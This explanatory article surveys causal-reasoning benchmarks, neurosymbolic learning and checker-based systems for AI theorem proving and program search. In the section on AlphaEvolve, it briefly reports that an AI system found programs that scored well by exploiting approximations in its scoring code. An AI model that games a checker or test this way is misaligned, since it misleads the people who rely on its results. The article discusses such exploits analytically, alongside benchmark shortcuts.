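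Built-in assumptions are another possible remedy. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data with a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also uses inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a network to prefer some patterns over others, to explain which world model a transformer learns.

### Causal parrots

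Language models learn from text that is full of statements about causes. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that they may therefore be "causal parrots". A model that has read many times that smoking causes cancer can repeat this without being able to work out what causes what. *CausaLab* (2026) applies the concern to testing, where a model may succeed by using memorised facts or cues in the wording.

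Memorised causal knowledge is still useful. Most people also learned that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing it. Pearl has accepted that text can contain information about interventions. The harder question is whether a model can reach correct causal conclusions that its training text did not contain.

Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions described in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), is meant to exclude factual knowledge. Each question lists which of several abstract variables are correlated or independent and asks whether a causal claim follows. Answering it takes the same kind of reasoning as the PC algorithm. According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), early language models scored close to random guessing. A smaller model trained on such questions scored 95% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed claims and false alarms. But even the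 best models trained this way lost much of their accuracy when researchers altered the questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that renaming the variables was enough to cause failures, and that newer models trained to reason step by step had an advantage over conventional ones.

CLadder (2023) tests all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph, usually gives some probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program. For comparison, they trained a random forest on surface features such as question length, certain words and the first two numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and for two types of question.

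| Model | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

The random forest did well because the program that generates the questions leaves patterns in them. For many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer. For collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate the answers, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting "hard"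 from "hard-working" in one question cut GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. They make a strong case that a high overall score does not demonstrate causal reasoning, but their own results fit less well with their explanation for the high scores. The random forest was at chance on deterministic counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under rules without exceptions, while both models with reasoning got at least 93% right. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 70% on collider bias, where the shortcut is simplest. Removing the probabilities also could not have reduced accuracy on collider questions to chance, because their answers never depended on the probabilities.

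On CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions, every commercial model tested scored about 50% when asked for a one-word answer, with or without reasoning. It is odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, so the prompt or the questions may be part of the reason. The random forest scored 79%, which suggests that this test also has shortcuts.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder is also limited because its questions supply all the information needed, including the graph, when choosing the graph is often the hardest part in practice. Other recent tests are more demanding. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) uses images and compares scores before and after adding constraints. GPT-5.5's score for identifying causal relations stayed at 82.3%, but its score for predicting the outcome of an intervention fell from 94.2% to 76.6%.

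*CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on causal data-science tasks. GPT-6 came first in one of its rankings with a pass rate of 96%, while Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM scored between 73% and 79%. In another, GLM 5.3 came first and GPT-6 Astra fourth, so the order depends on the measure.

CausaLab creates a new hidden causal model for each episode, which the agent has to discover by interacting with it, so memorised facts about causes are of little use. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) also tests whether models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, can run effective experiments. An agent that can intervene can learn more than observations alone reveal, and it can succeed on such a test without knowing the causal graph beforehand if training has taught it how to find one.

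## Networks trained with logical rules

A language model that fails a causal puzzle when someone renames the variables has not learned a rule in the logical sense. The rule that X exceeds Z if X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z holds whatever the letters stand for, whether digits or towers of blocks, and anyone can check each step of a deduction that uses it. But logic cannot start from pixels, and one false premise can lead to a false conclusion with no sign of doubt. Neural networks can recognise things in messy data and assign probabilities to their answers. Hybrid models are meant to combine the advantages of both.

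The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neural-symbolic systems into six types by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. Some systems use logic in training the network, while others run a separate symbolic program beside it, for example to search for proofs. In the first kind, an error in the final answer passes back through the rules and changes the network's weights.

### From two images to a sum

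DeepProbLog is a programming language that works this way. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) tested it on pairs of handwritten digits. The training data included the sum of each pair but no labels for the individual digits. The program has two lines. One declares a network that takes an image and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and the other defines the answer as the sum of the two digits.

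Suppose a pair has the label 3, and the half-trained network returns these probabilities:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image, p₁ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second image, p₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

DeepProbLog finds the digit pairs that add up to 3 and ignores the rest. It then turns the logic into arithmetic, with "and" becoming multiplication and "or" becoming addition:

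P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0)

= 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.34

The loss is −ln 0.34, or 1.08. A small increase in p₁(1) raises the total by half as much, because p₂(2) = 0.5. The same increase in p₁(2) raises it by only 0.2 times as much, and increasing p₁(7) has no effect. The chain rule then gives the effect of each weight on the loss. The pair (1, 2) supplies 0.30 of the 0.34, or 88%, so the weights change as they would if someone had labelled the first image "88% a 1, 6% a 2, 3% a 0 and 3% a 3".

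The sum of two digits rarely identifies either digit, but the same network has to fit thousands of sums. A pair that sums to 0 must be two zeros. Once the network recognises zeros, the sum of any pair that contains a zero gives the other digit.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that assigned each pair of images directly to one of the 19 possible sums.

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
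|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The ordinary network had to learn arithmetic as well as digits, so the comparison measures the benefit of building in the rules of addition. That benefit shrinks from 44 points to under 4 as the data increase, which fits Sutton's view of built-in knowledge.

The ability to reuse a trained network is harder to replace with more data. Manhaeve and colleagues put the trained digit network into a program for adding two-digit numbers, and the program got 93.4% of the sums right without further training. An ordinary network got 60.9% right when trained on 15,000 two-digit sums and 1.3% when trained on 1,500.

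The combination also tolerates noisy labels. When the researchers replaced 60% of the training labels with random numbers, DeepProbLog still scored 92.9%, against 52.7% for the ordinary network. With 80% random labels, its score fell to 46.4%. Adding a rule that a label may be random, with a learned probability, raised the score to 73.2%. The program estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random.

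### Rules as a penalty

Other designs use the rules more loosely. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares these designs using the rule that a car must stop if and only if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. If a network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

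With semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network can predict both the symbols and the action itself. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = −ln(total probability of the symbol combinations that fit the correct action)

In the example, this is 0.08 if the correct action is "stop" and 2.53 if it is "go". After training, the rules are no longer needed, so a prediction takes one pass through the network and uses less memory. But the network can then output both a red light and "go". DeepProbLog gives this contradiction a probability of exactly zero.

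Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the usual version, "a and b" has the value ab, and "a or b" has the value a + b − ab. Training raises the degree to which the rules are true. This avoids adding up all the combinations of symbols, but the results depend on how the rules are worded. "Red light and red light" means the same as "red light", but if "red light" is true to degree 0.5, the longer version is true only to degree 0.25. For some problems, the highest fuzzy score does not correspond to any assignment of true and false that satisfies the rules. Marconato and colleagues add that these networks get stuck in poor solutions more easily than those that use probabilities.

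Abductive learning works backwards from the answer. If the network reads two digits as 1 and 1 but the sum is 3, the method looks for the pair closest to that reading that adds up to 3, such as 1 and 2, and trains the network on that pair. The logic doesn't have to be differentiable, but the closest pair may be the wrong one.

### The cost of exact inference

Listing the four pairs that add up to 3 is easy, but 30 yes-or-no symbols have over a billion combinations. Computing the exact probability of an answer is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known method does this efficiently for every formula.

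DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling each formula into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications. For digit addition, preparing and compiling the formula took 0.01 seconds per example. For a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tried, it took 1.3 seconds, while running the network and the compiled circuit took only 0.05 seconds. The system can store and reuse circuits, so digit addition needs only 19, one for each possible sum. Reuse helps less when every example involves a new logical question.

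The alternative is to approximate, but simple guessing soon fails. If an untrained network guesses the digits of two ten-digit numbers at random, the chance that they have the right sum is at most one in ten billion, so almost none of the guesses would provide information about how to improve it. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proposes a method that samples only combinations that satisfy the formula and, unlike earlier approximations, estimates the gradient correctly on average. The paper also proves that approximating the gradient becomes tractable as the network's outputs approach 0 or 1. This guarantee helps less at the start of training, when the network has not yet learned to identify the symbols, than later, when its outputs have largely settled.

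### Right answers from wrong symbols

A more basic problem, which even unlimited computing power would not solve, is that a network can learn to predict the right labels while misreading the images. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. Each pair was labelled with the XOR of its digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The system learned to predict the label in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which leaves every XOR unchanged.

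This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system predicts the right answers from the wrong symbols. More data of the same kind cannot correct it, because both readings fit every example. The meanings of the symbols are not identifiable, and Locatello and his colleagues found the same for the factors behind an image.

One can count the shortcuts in a small task. In the driving example there are four combinations of pedestrian and red light. The network must read "neither" correctly, since only that combination means "go". The other three all mean "stop", so it can read each of them as any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 possible readings, 26 of them wrong. XOR has 15 wrong readings, but if the same network reads each image separately, only the exchange of 0 and 1 remains. Addition with all ten digits has no shortcut under that condition, because the sum of a digit with itself determines the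 digit.

A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues describe what could happen if engineers reused its network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would drive on even with pedestrians in the road. The shortcut would also undermine the checkable steps that are supposed to make these systems trustworthy. A formal proof that the car always stops for what the network labels "pedestrian" would give little assurance that it stops for actual pedestrians.

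### Remedies and their measured effect

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks on images of two coins, with each image labelled only "same" or "different". They varied the number of extra labels that identified one of the coins as heads or tails, and ran the experiment 100 times for each number.

| Images with an extra label | Intended symbols | Other consistent symbols | Task not solved |
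|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Ten labels were nearly enough for this task, but it has only two coins with two sides each. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of symbols, because it can fit the labelled combinations and still misclassify the others.

A second task can also help if it uses the same symbols. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the products as well, and say that only the correct reading then fits. This is not quite true, because a network that exchanges 4 and 5 gets the same sum and product. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 would rule out this exchange.

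Some remedies need no extra labels. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the written sum with a third image, and the network learned to read every digit as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. They added a penalty for using too few of the ten digits. The network still collapsed when the penalty had a weight of 2, sometimes learned the digits at 4, and always learned them at 8. Another remedy, requiring the system to reconstruct the image from its symbols, prevents a similar collapse, but a network that consistently swaps two digits can still reconstruct both. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that both remedies fail on harder tasks in rsbench, a set of tests for shortcuts.

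That paper proposes comparing each input with a few labelled examples of each symbol. If the symbols form separate clusters inside the network, one labelled example of each reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. Separate clusters are plausible for digits but less so for objects in a crowded street.

### Expressing doubt about symbols

If nobody can rule out a shortcut, the network's probabilities should at least reflect the uncertainty about which reading is right. For an image of 1 followed by an image of 0, the XOR label fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network should give each a probability of 0.5.

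Most neurosymbolic systems cannot express this because they treat the symbols as independent given the image, which makes the calculations faster. If each digit has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, independence gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25. Half the probability then goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong XOR. To predict the label well, the network has to give nearly all the probability to either (0, 1) or (1, 0). *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that independence biases systems towards definite answers, and van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent symbols can represent doubt between shortcuts only in very rare cases.

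Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute an earlier finding that the independence assumption biases networks towards definite answers. They used two images of digits to represent a red and a green light, with 1 meaning "on", and trained DeepProbLog to recognise whether at most one light was on. They found no such bias, and attribute the earlier result to a shortened loss that used only examples satisfying the rule. A network without the independence assumption did worse, because whichever combination of lights started with the highest probability tended to take over the probability of the others.

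Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task contains no shortcuts. Any pair that breaks the rule must be two 1s, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like and then work out the zeros. They tested several designs on both tasks. The joint network in the table assigns a probability to each combination of digits, while the sequential network predicts the second digit based on the first. The "spread" loss rewards equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

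| Network and loss | Symbols right, traffic lights | Symbols right, XOR | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Joint, spread loss | 75.7% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 99.9% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Sequential, spread loss | 88.8% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

All four predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed sequential network can handle both tasks, but it needed semantic loss to find the right symbols when the task determined them, and the spread loss to represent uncertainty when the task left more than one possibility.

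A designer therefore needs to know before training whether a task has shortcuts. A tool called countrss estimates how many there are. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats whether shortcuts exist as a constraint problem and traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights.

Another method, bears, trains several networks, pushing them toward different shortcuts. Their averaged prediction for a symbol is confident where they agree and uncertain where they disagree. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice, and asking people to label the most uncertain symbols removes shortcuts with fewer labels.

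### Reliability, data and computing power

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes the broadest case for combining logic and learning, arguing that it would make AI more reliable while using less data and energy. He proposes a cycle of extracting rules from a partly trained network, reasoning about them, building the results back into a smaller network and training again. Rules learned in one subject could then be reused in others, so each new task would need less data.

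D'Avila Garcez argues that a symbolic description makes chains of reasoning more reliable by stopping errors from accumulating, because logical rules apply exactly however long the chain is. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", for example, a system must first identify Stevie Wonder and then find his mother. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get ten steps right only about 60% of the time.

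This is true of the deductions but not of the facts they start from. DeepProbLog's 97.2% accuracy on single-digit sums implies that it reads each digit correctly about 98.6% of the time. A sum of two two-digit numbers involves four digits, so its expected accuracy is about 94%, close to the measured 93.4%. For two ten-digit numbers, accuracy would be about 75%, even though the program's arithmetic is perfect. Rules extracted from a network have the same weakness, because they only approximate what the network does. A rule drawn from a finite number of examples may not hold in every case it can be applied to.

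The claim about data has some support. DeepProbLog, trained on 3,000 pairs, came within 1.3 points of an ordinary network trained on ten times as many. The claim about energy is weaker, since d’Avila Garcez reports no measurements and exact inference adds computation that an ordinary network does not need.

He also says that scaling up language models has failed, and that a model may solve one reasoning problem but fail a very similar one. Recent tests support the second point better than the first. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, a trivial change of wording could make a model fail a causal question, but the newest models, when allowed to reason, answered over 90% of the deterministic counterfactual questions correctly. A logic program would answer all of them correctly, but someone would first have to translate the questions correctly into symbols.

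D'Avila Garcez uses the term "neurosymbolic AI" broadly, which makes his case harder to test. He counts distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one, as a step towards it, along with extra computation when a model answers. Language models already use both, so their successes could be evidence for his position as easily as against it.

To compare a language model directly with a hybrid system, researchers would give both the same images and rules, then change the rules. Existing tests of hybrid systems are too limited for this. In the August 2026 revision of their survey, Marconato and colleagues write that the field lacks benchmarks for how shortcuts affect performance in highly challenging settings. They list large real-world datasets, such as the ROAD-R driving videos, as unexplored.

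Large pretrained models might also remove much of the problem. Matching huge numbers of images to their captions requires a model to tell many objects and colours apart, which works somewhat like labelling the symbols. Marconato and colleagues consider this plausible but point to tests in which such models misidentified basic visual concepts. They also cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models had to invent both the symbols and a program for a task. The models reached high accuracy even though the symbols did not match their names.

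## Networks that propose and symbolic programs that check

A hybrid system can also keep the network and the symbolic program separate. The network proposes something, such as a proof step or a piece of code, and an exact program tests it. The test results determine which proposals the search builds on, and developers can train the network further on those that passed. Training doesn't require passing an error signal back through the rules, so the rules can be arbitrarily complex.

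The loop works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 10,403 takes some work, but confirming that they are 101 and 103 takes little more than one multiplication. The network can therefore be wrong most of the time. If one proposal in a thousand is right and the checker never errs, 3,000 independent proposals give a 95% chance of at least one success, and the failures use only computing time. But if the checker accepts 1% of wrong proposals, about ten wrong ones in every thousand pass along with the right one, so an accepted proposal has only a 9% chance of being right. Training on accepted proposals would then mostly teach the network to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

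Formal proofs suit the loop well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could a network.

Most questions have no such checker. A program can confirm that an adjustment formula follows from a causal graph, but it can't confirm that surgeons did not prefer fitter patients. A clinical trial does test a proposed drug, but it takes years and its results are noisy, so nobody can run a million of them. No exact test can show whether a policy is wise.

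### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Its symbolic engine combines a list of geometric rules with a program that solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes the loop:

1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds the results and repeats until it can derive nothing new.
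2. If the goal is among the results, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, a language model proposes an auxiliary construction, usually a new point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

Suppose the engine must show that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, but it has no rule about such triangles. It is stuck until the network proposes the midpoint D of BC. Now AB = AC, BD = CD, and AD is a side of both triangles ABD and ACD, so the two triangles have the same three sides. From this, the engine can use a rule it already has to conclude that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine could not have introduced D, since its rules only relate objects already in the diagram. A useless point from the network would waste time but could not make the proof wrong.

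Few olympiad proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh, Wu and He (2024) generated their own training data in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. A program drew random diagrams, and the engine derived everything it could about them. For each result, the program traced which facts the proof had used. If the proof needed a point that the result itself did not mention, such as D above, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained such a construction.

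AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. The best earlier result was 10, by Wu's method, which turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and solves them. According to Google DeepMind (2024), 25 is close to the average for human gold medallists.

However, the comparison overstates the network's contribution. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran Wu's method in *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, and it solved 15 problems. Combined with a deduction engine, it solved 21 on a laptop. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presented HAGeo, which keeps AlphaGeometry's loop but chooses the extra points with hand-written heuristics.

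| System | Neural network? | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, rerun | No | 15 |
| Wu's method with a deduction engine | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

With only 30 problems, the gap between 25 and 28 means little. But the table shows that these problems require a source of proposed constructions, which need not be a network. The 30 problems were also limited to those that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its successor solved 84%, but it had a richer formal language and a faster engine as well as a better language model, so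 the whole gain can't be credited to the model.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Other branches of mathematics have no engine that can derive everything worth knowing about a problem, but people can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step. A user proves a goal by entering commands called tactics. For example, to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n², the user enters the induction tactic, and Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones. The first is to prove the case n = 0. The second is to prove that if the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. This reduces to n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which an algebra tactic can prove.

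DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game in which the remaining goals are the position and tactics are the moves. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take, a search explores the promising ones, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. To create training problems, the developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and its network trained on the successes. Mistranslations did little harm because Lean could still check proofs of the mistranslated statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

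At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours in total. Scientific American notes that DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a journal.

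### Searching for programs

A proposal can also be a program, which a computer tests by running it. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, was an early attempt to learn reusable concepts as programs. It searched for short programs that fitted given examples, using a network to select functions to try. It then added fragments that the successful programs shared to its library as new functions. Finally, it trained the network on the solved problems and on random programs written with the larger library.

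Starting from basic operations on lists, DreamCoder built a function that finds the largest element, then used it to build one that finds the nth largest. With these it could write a short program for sorting. Written in the original operations, the same program would have needed 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that brute-force search would have taken more than 10⁷² years to find it. People can read the functions DreamCoder builds, unlike the concepts inside a network. But DreamCoder needed a suitable set of starting operations for each subject, and its programs stayed small.

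FunSearch, from DeepMind in 2023, replaced the growing library with a language model that could already write programs. Its best-known result is a large cap set, which is a set of grid points with no three on a line. Each point in this grid has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter at the other. Researchers wrote a fixed program that goes through the 6,561 points in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch ran each version, counted the points it kept and gave the best versions to the model as a basis for new ones. After about a million attempts, it had found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

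Anyone can quickly check this with a computer. The 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one other point would complete a line. The computer checks that none of those points is in the set. This confirms that 512 is possible, but it doesn't show whether 513 is.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, edits whole programs. The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. On a collection of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. But the scoring program has to be exact. When Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more problems in 2025, it sometimes found programs that scored well by exploiting approximations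 in the scoring, such as a condition tested at only some of the relevant points.

Running programs cannot show that no better program exists. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25, meaning that the work grows roughly as n^2.25 for n × n matrices. The result includes an algorithm that achieves this exponent, but only a proof can show that no other matrix multiplication algorithm has a lower one.

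### Olympiad gold in ordinary prose

In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı* (2025). A version of Google's Gemini got the same score. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean or a geometry engine, so they had to carry out the long deductions that AlphaGeometry had left to its symbolic part.

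A later OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

Lean can check formal proofs automatically, but it can't check proofs written in prose. When OpenAI tried its models on ten research-level problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Such review is slow and expensive, and experts make mistakes.

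*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a research group in Cambridge that had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models can now prove theorems without the group's insights, and Gowers writes that the group has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. Gowers still considers it valuable to understand how people find proofs, but no longer as a way to build a faster theorem prover.

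### The proofs of 2026

Proofs by the new models are usually formalized in Lean only after they are finished. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, and the Lean version was ready the next day. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. It implies the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two other central problems of analysis. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. Constructing it is the same kind of step as adding a midpoint to a triangle, but here the model that proposed the construction also did the deduction.

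On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a Lean version. The problem compares two ways of combining the entries of a matrix, the determinant and the permanent, which for a 2 × 2 matrix are ad − bc and ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut makes large determinants easy to compute, but the theorem shows that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. In the same month, an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a 17-million-line Lean proof, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

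OpenAI's release of 6 October gives some idea of how much checking matters. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that one model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. OpenAI later withdrew three, all from a cluster without Lean proofs. That is a low rate of known errors, but mathematicians can't have read most of the remaining manuscripts closely yet.

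### What a checked proof guarantees

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to read the statement and decide whether it means what they intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formal statement that overlooks this may differ from the intended one. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a similar caution from Anthropic's documentation, which adds that no human mathematician had checked the VP ≠ VNP proof.

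The formal proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems by finding a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

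Bugs in the checker itself are a much smaller worry. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions one in Lean's core that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. The usual protection is to run the proof through separately written checkers, and Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof passed three of them.

In software, the theorem to prove is that a program meets its specification. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists some of the bugs found in the process. One, in an image decoder, appears only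 with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random testing had little chance of finding it.

These proofs cover single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a simplified model of Linux. They also have the same limits as the fuzz tests. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would never crash, and it could satisfy such a specification. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, defining the specification will become the hard part of verification.

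Another Anthropic test, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), supports this. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, which occur when a program breaks a rule it should follow. When it tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found 8 bugs if it had to work out the rules itself and all 21 if the researchers supplied them. The models could recall some of the older bugs from training, which probably raises both numbers but doesn't explain the gap between them.

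### Whether hybrid AI won

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining networks with symbols, sees these developments as a vindication. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points out that leading language models do better when they can write and run code. A Python interpreter manipulates symbols by exact rules, so a model that uses one is a hybrid system. On this view, companies that had relied on scale alone have added the symbolic tools their critics recommended.

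The description is accurate, but it is broad enough to include a person using a calculator. We learn more by asking what each part contributes and what happens without it. AlphaGeometry's engine contained most of the system's knowledge of geometry and carried out every deduction, so the system could not have produced any proofs without it. The 2025 models won gold without a symbolic checker. Lean contributes the rules of logic and a library of known results, and for local smoothing it was used after the models had a proof. Networks now do most of the reasoning, as Sutton would have predicted, while symbolic programs still do the checking.

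Anthropic's bug tests support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 was also tested with a symbolic execution engine, which analyses a program for whole classes of inputs at once. This method found no bugs without the rules. With them it found 13, all while the model was reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two.

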